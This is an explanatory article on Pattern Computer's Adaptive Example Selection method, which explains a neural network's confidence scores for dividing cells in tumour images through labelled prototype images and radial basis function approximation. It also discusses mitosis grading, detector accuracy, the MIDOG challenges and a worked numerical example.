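# Adaptive Example Selection: Pattern Computer's method for explaining AI detection of dividing cells

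## Counting dividing cells, and what Pattern Computer published

Adaptive Example Selection (AES) is a method for explaining why a neural network classifies a cell in a tumour image as dividing. Pattern Computer, a company in Redmond, Washington, announced the method in March 2025 alongside a preprint, and a revised account appeared in *Scientific Reports* in early 2026. The network, or detector, marks cells that may be dividing and gives each one a confidence score between 0 and 1. AES then shows the cell beside a few real images that people have already labelled, some of which support the detector's classification and some of which contradict it. In *Adaptive example selection for prototype based explainable mitosis detection in digital pathology*, Banik, Kreutz-Delgado and colleagues (2026) claim that these examples closely reproduce the detector's scores for similar cells, that the detector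 works on several kinds of tumour, and that clinicians can use the examples to see what the model relies on and how uncertain its classification is.

### Dividing cells and their look-alikes

To make a slide, a laboratory cuts the tumour into slices a few thousandths of a millimetre thick and stains them with two dyes, haematoxylin and eosin (H&E). Haematoxylin turns the DNA in the nucleus blue or purple, and eosin turns most of the protein around it pink. In a cell that is not dividing, the nucleus looks round and purple, with a definite edge and a fairly open, speckled interior. A cell about to divide packs its DNA into compact chromosomes and breaks down the membrane around the nucleus, so the DNA appears as a dark clump without a definite edge, often with a slightly hairy outline.

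A cell in this state is called a mitotic figure, and its shape depends on when the fixative stopped it. Chromosomes lined up across the middle of the cell look like a dark bar from the side and a ring from above. A little later, they form two parallel bands that move apart. Because these differences are large, *A Subphase-Labeled Mitotic Dataset for AI-powered Cell Division Analysis* (Ivan, Hirling and colleagues, 2026) presents a collection of images labeled by phase of division.

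Many other things in a tumour are also small, dark and ragged. A common example is a cell in apoptosis, the orderly self-destruction that rids the body of cells it no longer needs. The nucleus of a dying cell also condenses, then breaks up into dense balls called apoptotic bodies. A pathologist can tell that the balls are too smooth and round for a dividing cell, and that the rest of the cell has shrunk and turned a deeper pink. These differences are hard to see in something as small as a cell. Nuclei that are merely dark, white blood cells, and cells that the blade squashed or the scanner left out of focus can also be mistaken for dividing cells.

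Detector developers plan for these look-alikes. *A Deep-Learning-Based Artificial Intelligence System for the Pathology Diagnosis*, a paper on tumours in the smooth muscle of the uterus, describes a network trained on 2,000 small image blocks. Mitotic figures appeared in 1,500 of them, and apoptotic bodies or other distractors in the other 500.

Because the tissue on a slide is dead, nobody can check a doubtful cell by waiting to see whether it divides. The closest thing to a check is a second stain, an antibody that picks out PHH3, a chemically altered protein that becomes abundant as chromosomes condense. Ganz, Marzahl and colleagues (2024), in *Information mismatch in PHH3-assisted mitosis annotation leads to interpretation shifts*, found that people label cells more consistently when they can also see this stain. Detectors that used only H&E images did not benefit from the more consistent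 labels in training or evaluation, but a detector that received both stains did. Ganz and colleagues attribute this to the second stain showing things that the H&E image does not contain. Some of the doubt about a borderline cell therefore comes from the limits of the H&E image, and looking more carefully will not remove it.

When AES shows a pathologist an image labelled "mitotic figure", the label is one or more people's reading of an H&E slide, and it has the same limits as any other reading.

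### From a count to a grade

Pathologists count mitotic figures because a tumour with many of them is growing fast. In breast cancer, the count is part of the Elston-Ellis grading system, in which pathologists rate three features from 1 to 3: how far the tumour still forms gland-like tubes, how irregular its nuclei are, and how many mitotic figures it contains. They then add the three ratings together. A total of 3 to 5 is grade 1, 6 or 7 is grade 2, and 8 or 9 is grade 3, the most aggressive. Doctors use the grade to help estimate a patient's outlook and decide on treatment.

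*Evaluating AI-Based Mitosis Detection for Breast Carcinoma in Digital Pathology* describes how a pathologist assesses the third feature. The pathologist first looks for the hotspot, the part of the tumour where dividing cells are densest, and then counts the mitotic figures inside it. The total for that set area is the mitotic count. The work is slow because the cells are clearly visible only at high magnification, and a tumour is enormous at that scale.

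For a hotspot of about 2 square millimetres, the usual table gives a rating of 1 for up to 7 mitotic figures, 2 for 8 to 14, and 3 for 15 or more. If a tumour has a 3 for its tubes and a 2 for its nuclei, 14 mitotic figures bring its total to 7, which is grade 2, while 15 bring it to 8, which is grade 3. Mistaking one apoptotic body for a dividing cell is then enough to raise the grade. Most tumours are not this close to a cut-off, but for those that are, a second opinion on a single cell is worth having.

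Pathologists can disagree about the count in two ways. They may choose different hotspots, which Rakha and colleagues often found to be the cause of significant differences between observers, according to the same clinical study. They may also classify the same cell differently. AES explains single cells, so it could help only with this second kind of disagreement, not with the choice of where to count.

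A 2021 competition, the MIDOG challenge, gives some idea of how hard the second problem is. It tested detectors on images from different scanners, and the organisers supplied a baseline network for entrants to beat. *Breast cancer survival prediction using an automated mitosis detection pipeline* reports that, on the test images, this network had a higher F1 score, a measure of accuracy that counts both missed cells and false alarms, than most of the human experts who tried the same task. The result is at least as informative about the experts as about the network, because the organisers scored everyone against labels that a panel of pathologists had settled by majority. Most experts working alone departed from those labels more than the network did.

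### Why a score alone is hard to check

Researchers have tried to automate the counting since 2008. The first public contest, on breast cancer images, followed in 2012, but its organisers took the training and test images from the same slides, which made the test easier than it looked. Interest has grown since. *Recent Advances in Automated Mitosis Detection in Digital Pathology*, a systematic review of work from 2018 to 2025, covers 60 papers that propose or test a method, 46 of them on breast tissue and 12 on more than one kind of tissue or image source. Hospitals have also been moving from microscopes to digital slides. According to *Explainability and causability in digital pathology*, regulators in many countries have approved these slides for clinical use, so the images a detector needs are increasingly available.

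A typical system scans the slide, picks out candidate cells and scores each one. In the breast cancer survival pipeline, for example, a network assigns each candidate a probability, and the software counts those above a fixed threshold in the 2-square-millimetre hotspot.

Suppose such a system has found 14 clear mitotic figures and gives a fifteenth candidate a score of 0.55, just above the 0.5 threshold for counting a cell as dividing. The pathologist can look at the cell again, but a careful pathologist would have done that anyway, and if the cell still looks doubtful, the score is no further help. It doesn't show whether the network responded to the ragged outline of the chromosomes or to a smear of dye. A score of 0.55 could come from a cell that experts would disagree about, or from an easy cell on a slide whose colours are unlike anything in the training images, and the pathologist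 should respond differently in each case.

The score may also not match the probability that a cell is dividing. Among cells that a network scores at 0.8, the share that are dividing might be 60 per cent or 95 per cent, unless someone has measured it and adjusted the scores to match.

Pathologists in other specialties face the same difficulty. *Interpretable multiple instance learning for hematologic diagnosis from peripheral blood smears*, which describes a system that diagnoses blood disorders, argues that for patient safety a doctor must be able to tell quickly whether a model relies on sound biology or on a spurious correlation. AES is meant to help the pathologist make a similar check for a single cell. It presents pictures with the number, and the pathologist can judge whether the doubtful cell resembles them. Pathologists are trained to compare cells with known examples, so the form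 of the explanation, at least, is familiar.

### The preprint and the journal article

The method first became public in March 2025. On 12 March, Pattern Computer issued a press release, *Pattern Unveils Adaptive Example Selection™ (AES™) Framework to Revolutionize Medical AI Interpretability* (2025), which pointed to a paper on bioRxiv, a server where biologists post papers before journal publication. The release presents AES as suitable for detecting tumours, classifying organs and identifying rare diseases, and eventually for industries outside medicine, but the paper's abstract covers only mitosis. The release also describes AES as "designed to improve diagnostic accuracy", which is odd because the method explains a score the detector has already given. It could improve accuracy only if the examples led a pathologist to correctly overrule the detector, and neither version of the abstract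 mentions a test of this.

The journal article's five authors are Mita Banik, Ken Kreutz-Delgado, Ishan Mohanty, James B. Brown and Nidhi Singh. Its abstract gives no affiliations, and the link to Pattern Computer comes from the press release, where the company presents the framework as its own research. AuntMinnie's report on the company's public launch, *Machine-learning firm launches pattern algorithms*, mentions a James (Ben) Brown who was working with the company on breast cancer prognosis. He is probably the fourth author, though this is based only on the name.

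The abstract changed considerably between the preprint and the journal version. The preprint, *Adaptive Example Selection*, describes "a small set of real-world mitotic images" that are most informative about a given case. The journal version calls the images "supporting and contradicting" and refers to both mitotic and non-mitotic prototypes, which are labelled images used as references for the new case. This is the most important difference for a pathologist, because mitotic figures alone can show what a doubtful cell has in common with dividing cells, but not that it has just as much in common with an apoptotic body.

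The earlier abstract gives more of the mathematics. It describes fitting the network's "confidence/belief function" with a radial basis function approximator, a sum of terms that each depend only on the distance from some central point, and calls the procedure Decision Boundary-based Analysis. The later abstract uses neither name. It says the examples "locally approximate the model's confidence surface", meaning the score as a function of the numbers by which the network represents an image, and gives a figure for how close the approximation is. The two descriptions are compatible, and the omission probably reflects a change of emphasis more than a new technique.

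Some of the new material fills gaps in the preprint's abstract. Banik and colleagues now name the detector, a Faster R-CNN, which is a well-known type of network for finding objects in images, and report its accuracy on mast cell tumours from the skin of dogs. They also say that earlier methods explain only which class a model chose, while AES is meant to explain the graded score.

The preprint's abstract describes controls that would let clinicians set their own decision thresholds and choose their own prototypes. The press release emphasizes these controls, but the journal abstract doesn't mention them. Perhaps they were left out to make room for the detector and its results. Still, testing an adjustable display is different from testing a fixed one, because two pathologists could see different explanations of the same cell.

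The journal version was out by 19 February 2026, about eleven months after the preprint, since a University of Pittsburgh web page last updated that day already lists the article under *Scientific Reports*. March 2026 therefore cannot be when the article first appeared, but it might be the date of the final edited text, because the journal often posts an accepted manuscript early and replaces it later. Pattern Computer did publish an announcement on 16 March, *Pattern Discovers New microRNA Drug For Treatment Of Glioblastoma Cancer* (2026), but it concerns a possible treatment for a brain tumour and does not mention AES.

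Neither abstract covers funding, competing interests or access to the data and code. The company's commercial interest is still clear from its press release, which puts a trademark sign after both the method's name and its abbreviation. The release's list of company trademarks includes neither.

### Pattern Computer

Pattern Computer emerged in 2018 after several years of secrecy. GeekWire reported then that it had 26 employees and contractors, had raised nearly $6 million, and was based in Friday Harbor, Washington, the home of Mark Anderson, who is still its chair and chief executive. It had just opened the office in Redmond, near Microsoft. Its senior staff came largely from big technology firms. The chief technology officer, Ty Carlson, had worked at Microsoft and Amazon, and the chief systems architect, Michael Riddle, had co-founded the software company Autodesk.

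Pattern Computer's main product is the Pattern Discovery Engine, proprietary software that looks for relationships among many variables at once. The company has applied it mostly to genetic and medical data, and the proposed brain tumour drug came out of that work. *Pattern to Host Advanced AI Day at FiRe 2026 Conference* (2026) lists many other fields, including veterinary medicine, air traffic, equity trading and compliance with European AI rules.

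AES takes a conventional neural network as given and approximates its behaviour from outside, whereas Pattern Computer distinguishes its engine from such networks. In the conference release, Anderson contrasts the engine with "conventional ML or neural network methods" and says that it yields equations which explain its results exactly. The company told Seattle Business that neural networks were "a sidebar for us". Anderson spends much of the conference release on transparency and explainable AI but never mentions AES, which he had called "an important key to unlocking AI's full potential in healthcare" at the launch in 2025.

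## How the detector finds dividing cells, and how accurate it is

AES explains the scores of a Faster R-CNN, a type of network that researchers at Microsoft introduced in 2015 for finding everyday objects in photographs. One part of the network first proposes regions that might contain an object, and another part then identifies what each region contains. Pathology researchers have used it often. *Recent Advances in Automated Mitosis Detection in Digital Pathology* places 13 of its 60 method papers in this family, more than in any other.

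Banik and colleagues report an F1 score of 0.84 for their detector on canine mast cell tumours, but their abstract does not describe the network's design, its training images or its score thresholds. Most Faster R-CNNs follow the same steps, so a typical one can illustrate how this one works, although Pattern Computer's settings may differ.

### From an image tile to a confidence score

A scanned slide is too large for a network to process at once, so software first cuts it into tiles. *Applicability of mitotic figure counting by deep learning*, which uses a close relative of Faster R-CNN, uses tiles of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. At a common scanning resolution of 0.25 micrometres per pixel, each tile is about a quarter of a millimetre on each side, a hotspot of 2 square millimetres fills about thirty tiles, and a nucleus is roughly 30 pixels across. Some systems, such as the one in *Scalable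 and Efficient Deep Learning-Based Pipeline for Mitotic Detection and Analysis*, overlap neighbouring tiles so that a cell cut in half at the edge of one tile appears whole in the next.

The tile first passes through the backbone, a series of filters that turns pixels into more abstract measurements. Early filters respond to edges and patches of colour, and later ones respond to combinations of these, such as a dark clump with a ragged outline. A common backbone is ResNet-50, a 50-layer network, which *Deep Active Learning for Automatic Mitotic Cell Detection* uses to find dividing cells in laboratory cultures. In a standard arrangement, the backbone reduces the tile to a grid of 64 by 64 positions. Each position corresponds to a square of 16 by 16 pixels and holds about a thousand numbers.

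A nucleus then spans only about two grid positions in each direction, which gives the network very little detail for distinguishing a ragged outline from a smooth one. Several of the modified Faster R-CNNs in the systematic review include changes meant to address this, such as spacing out the filters so that they cover a wider area without making the grid coarser. The numbers at each position also depend on pixels well outside its own square, so the tissue around a cell can affect the cell's score.

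A small network called the region proposal network then runs across the whole grid. At each position, it evaluates a fixed set of nine boxes of different sizes and shapes, called anchors, for a total of 36,864 per tile. It gives each box a preliminary score for containing an object and a rough correction to its position and size. The software keeps the best few hundred boxes.

The network then cuts the part of the grid under each surviving box out and resizes it to a standard shape, often 7 by 7 positions, so that large and small boxes yield the same quantity of numbers. The last layers, known as the head, condense these into a single list of one or two thousand numbers, the feature vector. From the feature vector, the head calculates a total for "mitotic figure", *z*ₘ, and a total for "background", *z*_b, and converts them into the confidence score *p*:

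*p* = e^(*z*ₘ) / (e^(*z*ₘ) + e^(*z*_b))

The score depends only on the difference between the two totals. If they are equal, the score is 0.5. If the total for "mitotic figure" is higher by 0.2, the score is 0.55, and if it is higher by 3, the score is about 0.95. A cell that scores 0.55 therefore has two nearly equal totals, but very different feature vectors can produce the same score. Some developers also train the network to recognise look-alikes as a separate class, which adds a third total to the bottom of the fraction.

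The head uses the same feature vector to correct the box a second time. It calculates a shift as a fraction of the box's width and a change in size as a power of e. For a box 40 pixels wide, a shift of 0.1 moves the centre 4 pixels to the right, and a size correction of 0.22 widens the box to 40 × e^0.22, or about 50 pixels. The vertical corrections work the same way.

The network usually puts several boxes on the same cell, and counting them all would inflate the total. The software keeps the box with the highest score and deletes any other box that overlaps it too much, then repeats this with the next highest box that remains. It measures overlap by dividing the area that two boxes share by the total area they cover together. Two boxes 50 pixels square, one 10 pixels to the right of the other, share 2,000 square pixels and together cover 3,000, so their overlap is 0.67. With a typical limit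 of 0.5, the software deletes the lower-scoring box. It can still count a cell twice near the end of division, when the chromosomes have separated into two bands. If the network puts a box around each band, the two boxes may overlap so little that the software keeps both.

The software then discards boxes whose scores fall below a threshold and counts the rest. Further checks often follow. In *Scalable and Efficient Deep Learning-Based Pipeline*, a first network passes on every candidate scoring at least 0.1, and a second network keeps those it scores above 0.5. *Artificial Intelligence-Based Mitosis Detection in Breast Cancer Histopathology Images Using Faster R-CNN* also adds checks, because the Faster R-CNN alone produced many false alarms. When a second network makes the final decision, its score is the one that needs explaining. Banik and colleagues mention only the Faster R-CNN and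 describe AES as "integrated" with it, so AES presumably explains the Faster R-CNN's score.

### What the network learns from

*Keeping Pathologists in the Loop and an Adaptive F1-Score Threshold Method* describes in fair detail how to train a Faster R-CNN on a different canine tumour, which grows from the walls of blood vessels. The researchers started with a network already trained on everyday photographs, then adjusted all of it on their own slides over 30 rounds of training. They kept the version with the smallest errors on images set aside for checking. Training reduced four errors together. Two were from the proposal network, which separates objects from background and places boxes around them, and two were from the head, which classifies the contents of the boxes and places the boxes more exactly.

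The head's classification error matters most for AES because it shapes the confidence score. The usual penalty for a labelled mitotic figure is −ln *p*, which is 0.60 when the score is 0.55 and 0.05 when it is 0.95. The penalty disappears only as the score approaches 1, so training pushes the score of every labelled mitotic figure towards 1. If three pathologists settled the labels by majority vote, training treats a cell that only two of them called mitotic the same as one that all three did. Such labels don't show the network which cells are borderline. It gives intermediate scores to cells that it has failed to separate into the two classes, which may or may not be the cells that pathologists find difficult.

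A tile contains far more ordinary nuclei than mitotic figures, and most of the ordinary nuclei are easy to reject. If a network trained on both in their natural proportions, most of its training examples would be cells it already classifies correctly. Some systems in the systematic review therefore concentrate training on the rejected candidates on which the network does worst, which tend to be cells that look like mitotic figures.

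How researchers divide the images between training and testing can matter as much as the design of the network. Two tiles from one slide share a patient, a batch of dye and a scanner. If one tile is used for training and the other for testing, the test can overstate how well the network will do on new slides. The study of canine blood vessel tumours avoided this by dividing its data by patient. It split the training patients into three groups and checked the network on each group after training it on the other two. Banik and colleagues' abstract does not describe how they divided their data.

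### What an F1 score of 0.84 means

To test a detector, researchers compare its boxes with the cells that pathologists have labelled. A true positive (TP) is a labelled mitotic figure that the detector found, a false positive (FP) is a false alarm, and a false negative (FN) is a mitotic figure that it missed. Precision is the share of the detector's finds that are correct, and recall is the share of the real mitotic figures that it found:

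precision = TP / (TP + FP)

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

The F1 score combines the two:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

Suppose a set of images contains 100 mitotic figures, and the detector finds 84 of them, misses 16 and raises 16 false alarms. Precision and recall are both 84/100, or 0.84, and F1 is 168/200, which is also 0.84. The detector reports 100 cells, which happens to match the true count even though 16 of them are not mitotic figures.

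Other combinations give the same F1 score but very different counts. A detector that finds 95 of the 100 dividing cells and raises 31 false alarms also scores 0.84, but it reports 126 cells. One that finds 75 and raises 4 false alarms scores 0.84 and reports 79. For a tumour near a grading cut-off, the first would tend to raise the grade and the second to lower it. Banik and colleagues' abstract doesn't give precision or recall, so readers can't tell from it whether their detector tends to overcount or undercount.

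F1 also depends on how common mitotic figures are. If the detector that finds 84 per cent of them and raises 16 false alarms were run on a tumour of the same size with only 25 mitotic figures, it would find 21 and miss 4. If the tissue were otherwise similar, it would still raise 16 false alarms. Its F1 score would drop to 42/62, or 0.68, although its ability to recognise a cell would not have changed.

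These results evaluate the detector, not AES. F1 measures how well the detector agrees with pathologists' labels, while fidelity measures how closely AES reproduces the detector's scores, including the mistaken ones.

### Domain shift and the MIDOG data

A detector that does well on one set of slides often does worse on another because the images differ in ways unrelated to cell division. Such a difference is called domain shift. The systematic review includes the institution, scanner, stain, cancer type and species in an image's domain.

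Changing the scanner can change the detector's score for the same cell. One scanner may render haematoxylin as a bluer purple than another does, which changes the filters' responses and the feature vector, and can move the score across the threshold. Resolution matters too. A nucleus 7.5 micrometres wide covers 30 pixels at 0.25 micrometres per pixel, but about 62 at 0.12. If a detector was trained at the first resolution and the software doesn't resize the image, nuclei scanned at the second will appear about twice as wide as those in its training images.

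Developers commonly deal with colour either by converting every image to a standard palette before the network processes it, as *Applicability of mitotic figure counting by deep learning* does, or by varying the colours at random during training so that the network relies on them less. *Automated mitosis detection in stained histopathological images using Faster R-CNN* uses both methods with the same type of network as Banik and colleagues. Neither method helps much with a tumour whose cells are a different shape.

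The main public resources for studying this problem come from the MIDOG ("mitosis domain generalization") challenges. The 2021 challenge used breast cancer images from different scanners. It supplied 150 labelled cases for training, with 1,721 mitotic figures and 2,714 look-alikes, and the organisers held back another 80 cases for testing. The 2022 challenge covered different tumours, with 354 labelled training images and 100 test cases spanning ten tumour types from people, dogs and cats.

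The organisers later enlarged the 2022 training data into MIDOG++, which contains 503 images and 11,939 mitotic figures. It covers seven kinds of tumour:

- human breast cancer, neuroendocrine tumour and melanoma
- canine lung cancer, lymphoma, soft tissue sarcoma and cutaneous mast cell tumour

This list matters for interpreting the 0.84, which Banik and colleagues describe as an example of "strong cross-tumor performance". They may have trained the detector on some tumour types and tested it on others, which would be good evidence that it copes with domain shift. Or they may have trained it on several types, including mast cell tumours, and tested it on new images of the same types, which is much easier. MIDOG++ is an obvious choice of training data for a project like theirs, and training on all of it would include mast cell tumours. The abstract doesn't list the tumours and scanners left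 out of training, so it's unclear which of these they did.

The name of the test set is also ambiguous, because "Canine Cutaneous Mast Cell Tumor dataset" could refer to the mast cell images in MIDOG++ or to a separate public collection of 32 whole slides of the same tumour. The abstract has no figures for other tumours, though "for example" before the 0.84 suggests that the authors have some. Authors usually choose a favourable example for an abstract, so the other figures may be lower.

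### The MIDOG 2025 challenge

The third challenge is the most demanding public test of these detectors so far. *Mitosis Detection in the Wild* (Aubreville, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) describes a test set of 122 cases from 12 kinds of human, canine and feline tumour, including mast cell tumours. Teams submitted their finished software, and the organisers ran it on images the teams had never seen.

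Earlier contests used only hotspots that experts had chosen, which resemble the areas where pathologists count but leave out most of the slide. For 2025, the organisers took three regions of 2 square millimetres from nearly every slide. A veterinary pathologist chose one as the hotspot, and software picked the second at random from the tissue. The pathologist chose the third to be as awkward as possible, with plenty of dying cells, inflammation, ink, folded tissue or blurred patches. Averaged over the participants, the results were:

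| Region | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotspot | 0.805 | 0.682 | 0.735 |
| Random | 0.614 | 0.685 | 0.638 |
| Challenging | 0.400 | 0.662 | 0.479 |

The detectors found about two-thirds of the mitotic figures in every region, but 60 per cent of the cells they marked in the challenging regions were false alarms, compared with 19.5 per cent in the hotspots. The paper's headline figure, a 208 per cent increase in false positives, measures this rise in the share of detections that were wrong, not the number of false alarms in a given area. The challenging regions also contained the fewest mitotic figures, so some of the increase would have occurred even if the detectors had raised no more false alarms there than in the hotspots.

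On these averages, a detector would report roughly 85 dividing cells for every 100 real ones in a hotspot and about 165 for every 100 in a challenging region, so no single correction to the count could fix both. Aubreville and colleagues conclude that nobody should use current detectors on whole slides without first validating them on whole slides or on a wider choice of regions. They also found no significant correlation between teams' F1 scores in hotspots and in challenging regions, although with only 14 teams in the final ranking, a moderate correlation would be easy to miss.

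A false alarm appears on the pathologist's screen, and an AES explanation that includes similar non-dividing cells might help the pathologist reject it. A missed cell has no box to click on, so AES could help only if the detector had proposed the cell and the software also displayed candidates below the threshold.

Results also varied widely by tumour. The median F1 score was 0.808 for canine haemangiosarcoma, a cancer of the cells that line blood vessels, and 0.444 for human glioblastoma, a brain cancer. In the challenging regions, glioblastoma's median was 0.010, so the typical detector made far more errors than correct detections. The low scores may reflect the tumour's appearance, but glioblastoma also had the fewest mitotic figures in the test (36), and its slides came from a new laboratory and a scanner with twice the usual resolution. Each tumour type in the test was scanned with a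 single model of scanner, so the results cannot separate the effect of the tumour from that of the equipment.

### Comparing 0.84 with other scores

Pattern Computer's 0.84 is higher than all of these results, including the average in hotspots, the best tumour's median and the winning team's overall score of 0.740. But its detector and the winning team's were scored on different tests, so the higher score does not show that Pattern Computer's detector is better.

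A detector's score can depend heavily on the test. In the systematic review, one detector scored 0.795 on images held back from the 2022 MIDOG data but 0.49 on an older breast cancer set that was not used in its training. On that older set, published scores range from 0.437 to 0.96 when researchers made their own split of the data, while the scores closest to the official test range from 0.559 to 0.72. Of the 60 papers reviewed, 42 report results from the researchers' own split, 9 test on a separate dataset, and 2 deliberately hold back an entire domain. The review rates the risk of bias as high in 50 of the papers and low in none.

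The fairest comparison for the 0.84 is with other results on canine mast cell tumours. The review reports an F1 score of 0.832 from a study that made its own split of the 32-slide collection, and 0.83 and 0.72 from two studies that used the collection as an outside test. Even these studies may have used different images from Banik and colleagues, but their results suggest that 0.84 is a good score for this tumour and close to what others had already achieved. That is enough for AES, which needs a competent detector to explain, not the best one.

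Scoring rules also differ. In MIDOG 2025, a detection counts as correct if it lies within 7.5 micrometres of a labelled mitotic figure, and a second detection of the same cell counts as a false alarm. A larger distance, or a rule that ignores duplicates, would raise every team's score. The organisers also add up the hits and errors from all regions before calculating the overall F1, so tumours with many mitotic figures affect the result most. Feline lymphoma had 657 mitotic figures, about 18 times as many as glioblastoma. Averaging the 12 tumours' scores would have weighted them equally.

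Disagreement between pathologists limits how much any score can mean. In the 2025 test, one pathologist labelled the cells with the help of the PHH3 stain, a second classified small H&E images of the same cells without knowing the first one's answers, and a third settled the disagreements. The first two reached a kappa of 0.48, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. When the detector's answer differs from the final label on a cell they disagreed about, it may match the answer one of them gave. The same detector could score higher on a test set with clearer cells, or with pathologists who had trained together.

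F1 measures a detector at a single threshold, so a team can raise its score by choosing that threshold well. Aubreville and colleagues therefore also measured how many mitotic figures each detector found as they varied the threshold to allow between 0 and 8 false alarms per image. A perfect score on this measure is 8. The team that won on F1 scored 4.195, the third lowest of the 14, while the team that came third on F1 scored highest, with 5.347. A detector can thus sort cells into two groups very well at its chosen threshold and still rank them poorly from least to most likely to be dividing. This matters for AES because it sets out to explain the detector's graded score, and an F1 of 0.84 is only weak evidence that this score ranks cells in the right order.

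## How a confidence score is rebuilt from similar images

AES approximately rebuilds the detector's confidence score from the scores of labelled cells that the network represents in a similar way, without testing whether the score is right. If a handful of these cells can reproduce a score of 0.55, a pathologist can look at their images instead of a calculation involving thousands of numbers.

### Distance between cells

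The comparison starts from the feature vector, the list of one or two thousand numbers from which the network calculates the score. To compare two cells, software subtracts one list from the other, squares each difference, adds up the squares and takes the square root:

‖*z* − *z*′‖ = √((*z*₁ − *z*′₁)² + (*z*₂ − *z*′₂)² + …)

Here *z* is a whole feature vector, not the totals in the earlier score formula. This is ordinary straight-line (Euclidean) distance in more than three dimensions. If the vectors had only three numbers, (1.2, 0.4, 3.0) and (1.0, 0.9, 2.8), the differences would be 0.2, −0.5 and 0.2, and the distance would be √0.33, or about 0.57.

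A short distance means that the network represents two cells similarly. Two dividing cells may be close because both have a ragged dark bar across the middle, or partly because they came from the same scanner. The distance also depends on the features' units, so a feature that ranges from 0 to 100 will affect it far more than one that ranges from 0 to 1. Soper (2023), in *Using an Opportunity Matrix to Select Centers for RBF Neural Networks*, notes that Euclidean distance is the usual choice but that Mahalanobis distance may work better in some fields, including pattern recognition. Mahalanobis distance adjusts for how much each feature normally varies and avoids double-counting features that rise and fall together.

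Developers could instead compare the pieces of the grid that the network cuts out under each box, but each piece holds roughly 50,000 numbers. The feature vector is the more natural choice for AES because it is much shorter and the network calculates the score directly from it.

### The confidence surface

Every possible feature vector has a confidence score. If feature vectors contained only two numbers, each cell would be a point on a map, and its score would be the height of the ground there. Clear mitotic figures would be on high ground near 1 and ordinary nuclei on low ground near 0, with a slope in between. This landscape is the confidence surface. The decision boundary is the line along the slope where the score equals the threshold, usually 0.5. The surface shows a cell's score and how quickly scores change around it, while a class label shows only which side of the boundary the cell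 is on.

In a standard Faster R-CNN, the head calculates each of its two totals as a weighted sum of the features, so the difference between them is a weighted sum as well. The surface then has an exact formula:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*a*·*z* + *c*)))

The expression *a*·*z* is the sum of the features, each multiplied by its own weight, and *c* is a constant. The decision boundary is flat, and the surface rises in only one direction. The surface's steepness is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 at a score of 0.5 and about 0.05 at a score of 0.95. The same small change in the features therefore moves a score near 0.5 about five times as far as a score near 0.95.

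The exact formula for the score adds up a thousand or more weighted features, few of which are likely to match anything a pathologist has a name for. An approximation based on similarity to real cells is less accurate, but each of its terms corresponds to a picture of a cell. Similarity also doesn't track the score exactly. The score depends on one direction through the feature space, while the distance used to measure similarity depends on every direction, so two cells with identical scores can be far apart.

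### Decision Boundary-based Analysis

*Adaptive Example Selection* says that Decision Boundary-based Analysis involves both "expanding" the network's confidence function and fitting it with radial basis functions (RBFs). Expanding a function usually means writing it as a sum of simpler ones. An expansion in RBFs fits the rest of the abstract much better than a Taylor expansion, the best-known kind, because each RBF can be centred on a labelled image. A Taylor expansion uses only the function's value and derivatives at a single point, so it would not use other cells.

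The general form is:

*g*(*z*) = *b* + Σ *w*ᵢ φ(‖*z* − *z*ᵢ‖)

In this formula, *g*(*z*) is the approximated score of the new cell, and each *z*ᵢ is the feature vector of one prototype. The kernel function φ turns the distance to that prototype into a similarity. The weight *w*ᵢ sets how strongly the prototype raises or lowers the score, and the baseline *b* is the score when no prototype is nearby.

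Soper gives the standard Gaussian kernel as φ(*r*) = e^(−*r*²/2σ²), where *r* is the distance and σ is the width. The similarity is 1 at zero distance, 0.61 at one width, 0.14 at two and 0.01 at three. Other kernels fall more slowly. *Learning a robust shape parameter for RBF approximation* (2024) lists several, including the inverse multiquadric, (1 + (ε*r*)²)^(−β/2), in which a smaller ε makes the kernel wider. With β = 1 and ε = 1/(σ√2), its value at four widths is 0.33, compared with 0.0003 for the Gaussian. An explanation that used the inverse multiquadric would give some credit to cells that hardly resemble the new one.

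In *Analysis of decision boundaries of radial basis function neural networks*, Jung and Lee (2000) divide such a formula into two steps. The first replaces the features with a list of similarities, one for each centre, and the second draws a straight boundary through the space of similarities. They call the first step dimension expansion, which fits when there are more centres than features. AES instead reduces about a thousand features to a few similarities. The second step makes the explanation readable because each prototype's contribution can simply be added to the others.

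Many local explanations use a straight-line formula instead. LIME, a widely used technique, fits a simple model around one case. In *Improving Local Fidelity Through Sampling and Modeling Nonlinearity*, Shrestha, Dubey and Liu (2025) criticise it for treating the local boundary as linear and so missing non-linear relationships. This criticism only partly applies to AES. If the feature vector comes from the end of the head, the boundary is flat, and the surface curves only because scores level off near 0 and 1, whereas a straight line would keep rising past 1.

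RBF networks can also classify images by themselves. In *New Radial Basis Neural Networks and Their Application* (2000), Karayiannis and Behnke used them to recognise handwritten digits. AES uses RBFs to imitate another network, so its targets are that network's scores instead of the correct answers. If pathologists labelled a cell as a mitotic figure and the detector scored it 0.55, the target for that cell is 0.55.

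Neither abstract specifies the kernel, the width or the fitting procedure. There are two standard ways to find the weights. Interpolation makes *g* equal to the network's score at every prototype, which gives one equation for each unknown weight. Least squares uses a larger set of cells around the new one and looks for the weights that make this sum as small as possible:

Σ *k*ⱼ (*p*(*z*ⱼ) − *g*(*z*ⱼ))²

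Each term is the squared difference, for one cell, between the network's score and the approximation, and *k*ⱼ is larger for cells closer to the new one. Least squares would suit AES well because it can adjust the weights of a few prototypes to match the scores of many cells. Either way, the software also has to choose the prototypes, which it can do before or during the fitting.

### A worked example

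The numbers in this example are invented. It uses interpolation and a feature vector with a single number. The kernel is a Gaussian of width 1, so φ(*r*) = e^(−*r*²/2), and the baseline is 0.5. A mitotic prototype at position 0 has a network score of 0.90, and a non-mitotic prototype at position 2 has a score of 0.20.

The prototypes are 2 apart, so their similarity to each other is e^(−2), or 0.135. The approximation matches both scores if:

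*w*₁ + 0.135*w*₂ = 0.90 − 0.5 = 0.40

0.135*w*₁ + *w*₂ = 0.20 − 0.5 = −0.30

The solution is *w*₁ ≈ 0.449 and *w*₂ ≈ −0.361. Both weights are slightly larger in magnitude than 0.40 and 0.30 because each prototype has to offset the other's effect at its own position.

Now suppose that a new cell is at 0.8. It is 0.8 from the mitotic prototype and 1.2 from the non-mitotic one, which gives similarities of 0.726 and 0.487. Its approximated score is:

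*g*(0.8) = 0.5 + (0.449 × 0.726) − (0.361 × 0.487) = 0.5 + 0.326 − 0.176 = 0.65

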